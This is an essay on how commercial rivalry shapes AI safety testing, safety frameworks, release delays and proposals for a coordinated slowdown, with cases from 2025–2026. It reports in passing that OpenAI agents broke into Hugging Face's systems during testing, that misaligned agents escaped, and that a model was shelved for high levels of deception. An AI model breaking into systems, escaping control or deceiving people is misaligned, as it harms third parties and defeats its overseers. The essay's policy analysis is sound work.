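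According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models do better on demanding tasks while producing less text. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index, scoring 62 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65, and cost about $4 per task, compared with $26.54 for Fable. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese technology report, gives these figures and also collects complaints that the model was unstable, communicated badly and made things up more often. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, said it was the first frontier release from OpenAI since GPT-4.5 in which he saw no obvious improvement. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable eight minutes after it came out, which left him little time to test it unless he had early access.

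OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have used those weeks to fix the problems it had found, or it may have rushed to release a replacement. The complaints about poor communication fit either explanation, because even extensive testing can miss this flaw if the tests mostly measure whether the model finishes the task.

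## What haste does to safety testing and safety rules

Customers soon notice and complain when a chatbot communicates badly, but they can't see whether its maker spent two days or two months checking that it won't help somebody build a weapon. A company in a hurry can therefore save time on safety work without losing customers, at least until something goes wrong.

Some of this work does leave a public trace. Testers describe how much time and access they got, companies publish system cards and safety frameworks, and now and then a company admits to breaking its own rules. But a decline in any of these may have nothing to do with a rival:

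| What outsiders can observe | Another possible cause | What would point to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Less time for testers | Automated tests, or a smaller change to the model | A longer testing plan that the company cut after a rival's move |
| A late system card | Slow writing or legal review | A launch date that moved ahead of the report |
| A looser safety framework | The old rule was unclear or unworkable | A reference to competitors in the text or in a memo |
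| A broken rule | Poor record-keeping | Managers who knew of the breach and cited a rival |

### Less time for testers

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to the news summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but by 2025 they sometimes got less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI said it still put safety first, through automated tools and tests of nearly final models.

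The eight people's accounts are good evidence that testing time fell, but not of why it fell. OpenAI gave a different reason four days later in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. A company that releases a modest update every month can't reasonably spend six months testing each one. Rivalry may still be the underlying cause, since it forces companies to release often. In that case, it shortens testing without moving any particular launch date, so looking for moved dates won't reveal its effect.

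Small updates also add up. If each of twelve updates makes a model 5% better at some dangerous task, the last version is about 80% better than the original, although no tester saw a large jump.

Automated tests can't replace the slowest tests, such as trials that measure how much a model helps novices. Anthropic (2026) reported when it revised its safety policy that February that its models passed most of the quick biology tests. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models become available before such studies finish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices, found that none had run such a trial on the flagship model it assessed.

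Outside testers made similar complaints in July 2026. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were getting far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on how fast they could use it.

Limited access to a model weakens testing just as limited time does. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, each requiring 200 requests to the model, and five groups share a connection that allows ten requests a minute. Each group can make about 20,000 requests in a week, enough for 100 tasks. By the 3/n rule, completing those 100 tasks without a failure rules out only failure rates above 3%, compared with 0.6% for all 500. Each group would need five weeks to finish the test, or five times the access to finish it in one.

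Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks testing periods are short and access is limited because companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". If so, a slower race might not help much, since a company with months to spare could still give outsiders only a week. Money is also a problem. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that information about a single unpublished software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, information about 20 flaws, the number OpenAI used in its new test of Astra, would cost $1 million to $2 million.

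Delaying a launch also does not prevent harm that happens before it. That July, during safety testing, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models earlier because a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

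Testing periods can also get longer. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted its abilities assessed before its public release. OpenAI later delayed Astra for extra tests.

### Late reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its system card, which Google calls a model card, about three weeks later. Google called the first version experimental and said it had already tested the model for safety. But the experimental label doesn't protect users, and within days anyone could use the model in the Gemini app.

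Google launched the model before publishing its model card, so publication wasn't a condition of launching, but the tests may still have been done on time. Google was under pressure to catch up with OpenAI, though no public document connects its decision to launch without the card to a rival.

California's law now forbids such a gap, but only for models above its computing threshold, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of OpenAI's revenue, so a large company probably complies more to protect its reputation than to avoid the fine.

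New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act also require safety frameworks, according to Anthropic. Companies that sign the EU code give regulators a report on each model. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules.

AI companies have kept up publishing information better than other safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got their best grade from the Future of Life Institute for sharing information. Publishing is also one of the easiest ways to improve, since a company can release a report on launch day without delaying the launch.

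### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The wording of safety frameworks provides more direct evidence of competition. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first:

1. confirm that the risks had really changed;
2. acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
3. judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
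4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The reasoning behind the third condition is that a criminal who can already use one unguarded model gains little from a second. But every company can reason this way, and the added risks accumulate. Suppose a careless company's model raises the chance of a serious attack by 2 percentage points a year, and five other companies then relax their safeguards, each adding another 0.2 points. Each can say that its own contribution is too small to matter, but together they add 1 point, half as much as the careless company did.

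The fourth condition doesn't prevent this, because it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer. If that developer has almost none, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective.

The second condition at least means that the public should find out if OpenAI uses the clause. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time, and Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute later listed it as one of the ways companies had weakened their commitments. Fortune also reported that OpenAI no longer required tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI had moved persuasion to its other policies, and its stated criteria for what the framework covers were about the kind of harm, not about rivals. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the website ailabwatch, described the new document as better organised than the old one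 but said it "isn't much of a commitment", because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, this time to make it stricter. It had found that Astra might be at the Critical level, and another of its models had broken into Hugging Face. It promised more monitoring and earlier safeguards during development, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said the changes weren't simply a reaction to the break-in. Still, a company can more easily argue for stricter rules after an accident, even while its rivals keep launching products.

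### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise than OpenAI and then withdrew it. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment also covered releases. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that does not commit the company to pause unilaterally.

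The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk to society depends on what all AI developers do, not just one.
2. If one developer pauses and the others don't, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace".
3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and help the public.
4. Therefore, pausing alone could make the world less safe.

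The first premise is clearly true. The second is less certain, because companies sometimes hurry only because a rival is close, and may slow down if the rival does. The third depends on the length of the pause. A few weeks probably wouldn't ruin a company with Anthropic's revenue, but two years might. Even if the argument works, it better supports an exception for long pauses that rivals ignore than dropping the commitment altogether. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

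Anthropic's other reasons were that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. For example, the research organisation RAND described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Competition was therefore only part of the explanation, but this is the clearest case of it changing a safety rule, because Anthropic wrote that reason into the policy itself. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

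Anthropic's new policy replaces its old commitment with promises that depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic clearly leads in developing such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, when a company is most tempted to skimp on safety.

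A promise to be careful if everyone else is careful makes sense in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to test as long as its rivals do. But it requires evidence about every rival. If Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each of four competitors, and these chances are independent, the chance of getting strong evidence about all four is only 41%.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no company's safety commitments were worth anything. In April, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company is free to do that, but the old policy was valuable because it made pausing an obligation.

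The best defence of removing the rule is that an honest, modest promise is better than an ambitious one that the company will break under pressure. But the ambitious promise seems to have been useful. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, because it couldn't launch certain models without them. The rule worked while the required safeguards were practical, and Anthropic removed it before reaching the levels where they might not be.

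### Whether companies follow their rules

A company can also leave a strict rule in place but fail to follow it. Anthropic's (2026) public log of changes to the policy lists several lapses from the first year. One set of tests was three days late, a minor lapse. More seriously, some tests left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try a task several times and keeping the best answer. Someone misusing the model may need only one success, so a test that allows a single attempt can make a dangerous model look fairly safe.

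Anthropic judged that these lapses posed little risk. The lateness wasn't obviously due to pressure from a rival. The policy required new tests every three months, and Anthropic extended this to six because the shorter interval led to rushed work. A safety rule can itself cause haste if it requires tests more often than staff can do them well.

Companies can also change a rule shortly before they have to meet it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards, which it put into effect the same month. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. Anthropic called the revision minor, and perhaps no company could have met the broader standard. But an outsider who checks only whether Anthropic met its standard would miss the change.

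Under the 2026 policy, an outside organisation will check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were safe. OpenAI has an internal safety group that reviews its safeguards, but the company's leaders can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. A chief executive worried about a rival's launch is a poor choice to make the final decision on safety, although an overcautious committee can also be wrong.

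### Safeguards that have grown

Some safety practices improved during the same years. Anthropic hoped its first policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies copied one another's safeguards, and to some extent it did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and some companies later added filters against biological weapons. By mid-2026, five of the nine companies in the index had published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute noted that leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so regulation probably caused some of the improvement.

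Companies can also lose money by being careless. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they blame on chatbots, and a jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta over children's safety. That is about two days of OpenAI's revenue, so a single verdict of this size wouldn't outweigh a large commercial advantage, but many might. A government can also take away the advantage of an early launch. Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it.

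Lawsuits and bad publicity are best at making companies careful when victims can tell which product harmed them. They do much less to discourage a company from slightly raising the risk of a terrorist attack, because nobody may ever know which model helped. And if the damage is large enough to bankrupt the company, it can't pay the full amount, so the threat of having to pay gives it too little reason to be careful.

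### Two expert assessments

The *AI Safety Index* for summer 2026 assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven specialists graded the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral failed. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled promises to pause if their systems neared dangerous levels of ability, in some cases by making the promises depend on what competitors do.

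There are reasons for some caution about the grades. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI, and several of its reviewers are known for their worries about it, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their weights and let customers choose their own safeguards. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey, and a secretive company may score worse than it deserves. The institute also added indicators for military use and serious incidents after the previous edition, so a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean a company's testing got worse. The finding about broken promises is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

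*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 specialists about what competition might lead to. Its three rounds, held between September and November 2025, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

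On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as before. This category covers races between states as well as companies, so the figure isn't an estimate for product launches. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. The financial threshold is much lower, and is about what Alphabet lost in market value the day Bard's mistake came out.

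The experts may also be too pessimistic. Many study AI risks for a living, some volunteered for the survey, and, according to the study, specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Their comparisons between risks are probably more useful than the numbers. With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for competition fell by more than half, to about 7%. Their estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell by less than half, to about 12% each. The experts therefore seem to regard competition as one of the more fixable dangers, though each had to imagine what the precautions would be.

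## Holding back a release, alone or together

Waiting is the most direct precaution against a hasty release, and AI companies have held back several important models since 2025, sometimes while a rival was launching one. Still, companies usually object that if they waited, a less careful rival would take their customers. More than a thousand employees of AI companies accepted a version of this objection in July 2026, when they signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

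A company can delay a launch, limit who gets the model, cancel the launch or pause training. Only a pause in training directly slows the race to build stronger models. A company that cancels a launch can immediately start training a successor on the computers that would have served customers.

| Model | What the company held back | How long | What a rival released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight models, July 2025 | The launch | About three weeks | Kimi K2 |
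| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Public access | Nine weeks, until Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Access, on government orders | 19 days | GPT-5.6, to selected partners |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Public access, at the government's request | Up to about two weeks | Grok 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | The launch, some training and some cybersecurity functions | 27 days from warning to launch | Claude Fable 5.1 |
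| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The launch, permanently | 50 days until GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Not yet known |

### Delays, limits and a cancellation

On 11 July 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was delaying the open-weight model it had planned to release the following week, because it needed time for more safety tests. He pointed out that a company can't take weights back once they are out. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, the same day, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its own. But when OpenAI's models came out on 5 August, the company reported that it had deliberately trained one of them to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, and that even this version stayed below its High threshold. This test is useful only before the weights are published,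 which gives the official explanation some support.

Anthropic limited access to Mythos because the model could find and exploit flaws in other people's software. On 7 April 2026, the company revealed that Mythos had done this with flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used programs for nearly two decades. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complained that companies alone decided what to release and when, and that nothing would have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos too. A leak involving Mythos the same week also made the publication doubt Anthropic's security, which the company needs in order to enforce limits on access.

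The US government imposed or requested the next two holds. The Commerce Department's suspension of Fable 5 lasted until 1 July. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks in its models and to work with the government on future releases, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The hold on GPT-5.6 ended on 9 July, when OpenAI launched the model publicly.

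After its agents broke into Hugging Face later that month, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its training systems and added monitoring. It delayed a large reinforcement-learning run for later versions of Astra until 28 August and some smaller experiments for longer.

OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra itself, once it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* said this might be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI hadn't announced a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. The delay also came at a convenient time for OpenAI, since Anthropic launched no new model in August.

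OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming the decision on 28 September after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited what the company considered high levels of deception.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol and its always-on agent the next day, so it stayed in the news despite giving up a product. Its new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November, between 17 and 47 days late, depending on which day in October OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI evidently judged that this version met the standard its predecessor had missed. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it, and it was under more pressure to pass a model in November than it had been in September.

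### Less flattering explanations

A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising the model's power. The linguist Emily Bender objected to a 2023 call for a pause on similar grounds, arguing that such warnings benefit AI companies by exaggerating what their products can do. That benefit could explain some of the attention Anthropic sought for Mythos. It doesn't explain the end of GPT-6.1 Astra very well, because a company seeking publicity would be unlikely to announce that its model deceives people. OpenAI also confirmed the decision only after a newspaper had reported it.

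A shortage of computing power may have made some of these decisions to hold back models easier without being the reason for them. Holding back a model can save computing power, which would help a company that couldn't serve everyone willing to pay, and the cynics Siegler mentions suspected something like this. But a company with too many customers can raise its price. It doesn't need to choose customers by profession, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or restrict only cybersecurity work, as OpenAI did with Astra. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra also wouldn't have saved much if customers kept using the previous Astra instead.

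### What waiting has cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back leading models in 2026 and remained leaders. These cases show that some companies can delay a release by a few weeks without losing their lead.

The commercial loss from such a wait is probably modest. OpenAI's revenue is $1.35 billion a week. If each week of delay loses 2% of that, the made-up figure used earlier, a wait of 17 to 47 days would cost between $66 million and $181 million. The higher figure is about 0.3% of a year's revenue. This estimate could be far too low if large customers signed long contracts with Anthropic in October, but developers' willingness to try new models within weeks suggests that OpenAI could win many of them back.

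Companies also choose when to hold back, and they presumably do it more readily when they expect to lose little. The suspension of Fable 5 is therefore a better test of how much a company loses by holding back than the voluntary delays are, because Anthropic didn't choose it. Anthropic lost its most capable public model for 19 days, and in November its revenue was still running ahead of OpenAI's. But 19 days is not long, and Anthropic might have been further ahead without the suspension.

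Investors have not obviously punished restraint. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors think of a delay, particularly since the shares had fallen below their issue price the week before. Still, it counts against the idea that shareholders would make any such announcement impossible.

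None of these holds lasted longer than about nine weeks. The evidence doesn't show that a company could stop for a year while its rivals continued, which is closer to what the petition's signatories worried about.

### From an open letter to a White House accord

The best-known early attempt at joint restraint was a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* supported the request but noted that several supposed signatories had not signed and that the institute's main funder was Musk, who had AI ambitions of his own. No leading company paused, and Musk launched a rival to OpenAI the same year.

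In 2026, the calls for restraint came from inside the AI companies. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, and Willison counted 1,324 employees of frontier companies among its signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the signatories warned that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research and urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

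The petition asked governments to act but did not bind any company. OpenAI launched Astra five weeks later. Three days after the launch, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies had common safety standards. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes the passage.

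Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI has been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI.
2. Agents as misaligned as the ones that broke out in July, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.
3. Today's models are good enough to teach researchers how alignment goes wrong, so extra time would be useful.
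4. Therefore, companies should slow the growth of capabilities until safety work catches up.

Amodei uses the third premise to distinguish his position from the 2023 letter, which he thinks made little sense. The models of that time couldn't deceive or act on their own coherently, so in his view there was little to study. This is a fair point about alignment research, but it is less convincing about the other purposes a pause might have served, since legislators and teachers could have used six months in 2023 whatever the models were like.

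Dario Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees; companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress; and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman said OpenAI would do the same and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres at the time.

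OpenAI's quick reply is some evidence for the race to the top that Anthropic hopes for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says this happens through recruitment. Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then become more interested in those practices. This could plausibly spread inexpensive measures, such as giving evaluators desks and badges, but nobody has shown that it can get a company to give up a lead.

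Critics quickly suspected self-interest. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked why anybody should let the industry regulate itself. Anthropic did not postpone its listing. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it would hold off going public that year while it continued its safety work.

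A leading company would gain from a rule that froze everybody's position, and a requirement for resident evaluators would be harder on a small company than on Anthropic. But if the big companies mainly wanted regulation as a barrier, they would probably lobby for it consistently. The New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of the opposite, citing its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states (Axios). His accusation suggests that a company might support restraint in general but resist any rule that would apply to it.

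Launches resumed ten days after the essay, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI followed within hours with GPT-6 Sol and Luna. These releases were compatible with what Amodei asked for, though they look hypocritical. He had written that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, and none of the three models was a major step up in ability. They offered an existing level of ability at a lower price. But cutting prices makes a joint slowdown harder, because a price war leaves each company with less money to spare.

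On 29 September, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*, 2026.) Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline limits how fast a company may train or release models, but the auditors could provide one of the things a real limit would need.

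### What a joint slowdown needs

An agreement to slow down has to set a measurable limit. Companies need a way to verify that their rivals are keeping to it, and the law has to allow such an agreement. The agreement must also cover competitors abroad, or give companies a reason to comply even if those competitors don't.

| Requirement | What existed by early December 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
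| A measurable limit | Proposals based on computing power, pretraining loss or waiting periods | An agreed choice |
| Verification | The first embedded evaluators; auditors due by 31 December | Penalties, and coverage of every company |
| Cover under competition law | A request for a US waiver | An equivalent route in the EU |
| Rivals abroad | A US–China hotline for incidents | Any shared limit |

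#### A limit

The older proposals rely on the size of a training run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that this measure was weakening because companies were getting more of their gains from models that reason at length during use. Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss has a similar weakness.

Amodei's second essay instead proposes that after training a model that advances the frontier, a company should have to wait a set time before using it to help build the next one. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

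Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this offer almost laughably small. He supposes that AI which improves itself might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. Only the legal version would therefore come close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk. Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

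Anybody with access to the company's records can check whether it observed a waiting period. But the company still has to decide which models "advance the frontier", and it could split one large improvement into several smaller ones that don't individually meet that description.

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a different kind of limit. Whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once they had adequate precautions. Under this scheme, Anthropic and Google would have had to stop some of their research in August 2026, when OpenAI found that Astra might be at the Critical level.

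This would fix a problem with acting alone, which is that the company that looks hardest for danger loses time. But it would also let a company that is behind halt the leader by reporting a dangerous result of its own, even if the leader already had good safeguards, so somebody independent would have to confirm the result.

#### Verification

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company promised them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find.

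Better evidence about rivals makes a conditional promise more useful. In the earlier example, an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each of four rivals gave only a 41% chance of getting it about all of them. If embedded evaluators raised each chance to 95%, the chance for all four would be 81%.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish the bank. An evaluator who finds that a company has broken a voluntary promise can only publish the fact. Publication may start a scandal, but the company could also ask the evaluator to leave.

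#### Competition law

Agreements between rivals to produce less can break competition law, because cartels use them to keep prices up. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, identifies four concerns that cooperation between AI companies could raise: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing sensitive information. Joint safety tests mainly involve sharing sensitive information, while an agreement to pause development restricts output almost by definition. Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit may deter companies from cooperating, even if they would win, and suggests new legislation or official guidance to clarify what they may do.

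Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Constantin points out that the European Commission can't simply grant one, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and informally protects agreements on standards only when they concern sustainability.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because a joint delay would cause the kind of loss to customers that competition law exists to prevent. If OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in September 2026 to launch nothing for a month, a business spending $100,000 a month on Opus 5 would have missed a month of the 40% saving that Opus 5.5 offered, or $40,000, and the companies' other customers would have lost out too.

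The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree about. If they share a rule on how to test models, each can still launch as soon as its model passes. If they limit training of the strongest models, they can still compete on price. An agreement on launch dates would do the most to end the race, but it would also be the most like a cartel. A law that set the same minimum testing period for every company would avoid much of this risk, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. OpenAI says in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, so it ought to accept such a law in principle.

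#### Rivals abroad

US politicians' most common objection is that China won't slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* answers that the United States has about ten times as much computing power, so it has room for some caution. If safety rules used up a tenth of that power, the advantage would fall only from ten times to nine. This is a good argument for more testing but a poor one for a long pause, because extra computing power provides no lead while it isn't being used for training.

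US restraint might also slow Chinese companies a little. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American models they draw on would be less capable. The effect would be largest for companies that closely follow US work and smallest for any that could make progress independently.

How much foreign cooperation a slowdown needs depends on how long it has to last. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) thinks in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the US could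 without losing.

This disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. If another year or two would solve most of the problem, companies in democratic countries might be able to hold back that long by agreeing among themselves. If it would take a decade, they couldn't, and an agreement without China would only postpone the danger. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* adds that countries are less likely to follow rules they had no part in writing. The US and China have so far set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which could help them trust each other but doesn't restrict what either country does.

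### Keeping the strongest models in-house

By November 2026, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop releasing the most advanced models. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

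The case for keeping a model in-house is that criminals can't misuse it and competitors can't copy it. Keeping it in-house also removes the need to rush, because there is no launch date for a rival to beat. The company could still earn money by selling products built on the model for particular fields, such as science or mathematics, without giving customers open access to the model itself.

But this restraint mostly limits customers, and the company itself might use the model more. It could use the model to help build the next one, which would increase its lead over the public. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in July were also unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

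Anthropic's 14-day rule is short, but it rightly limits what a company does with a model whether or not anyone can buy it. A rule that applied only to launches would not cover a model kept for internal use. If companies kept their strongest models internal, the public would lose its main clue to how fast they were progressing, and outsiders would depend almost entirely on embedded evaluators and what the companies let them publish.

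## Chatbots in education

No AI company is known to have held back a product because students might learn less from it. This harm is hard to detect before a launch because schoolwork usually improves while a chatbot is helping with it. Finding out whether students have learned anything requires testing them without the chatbot.

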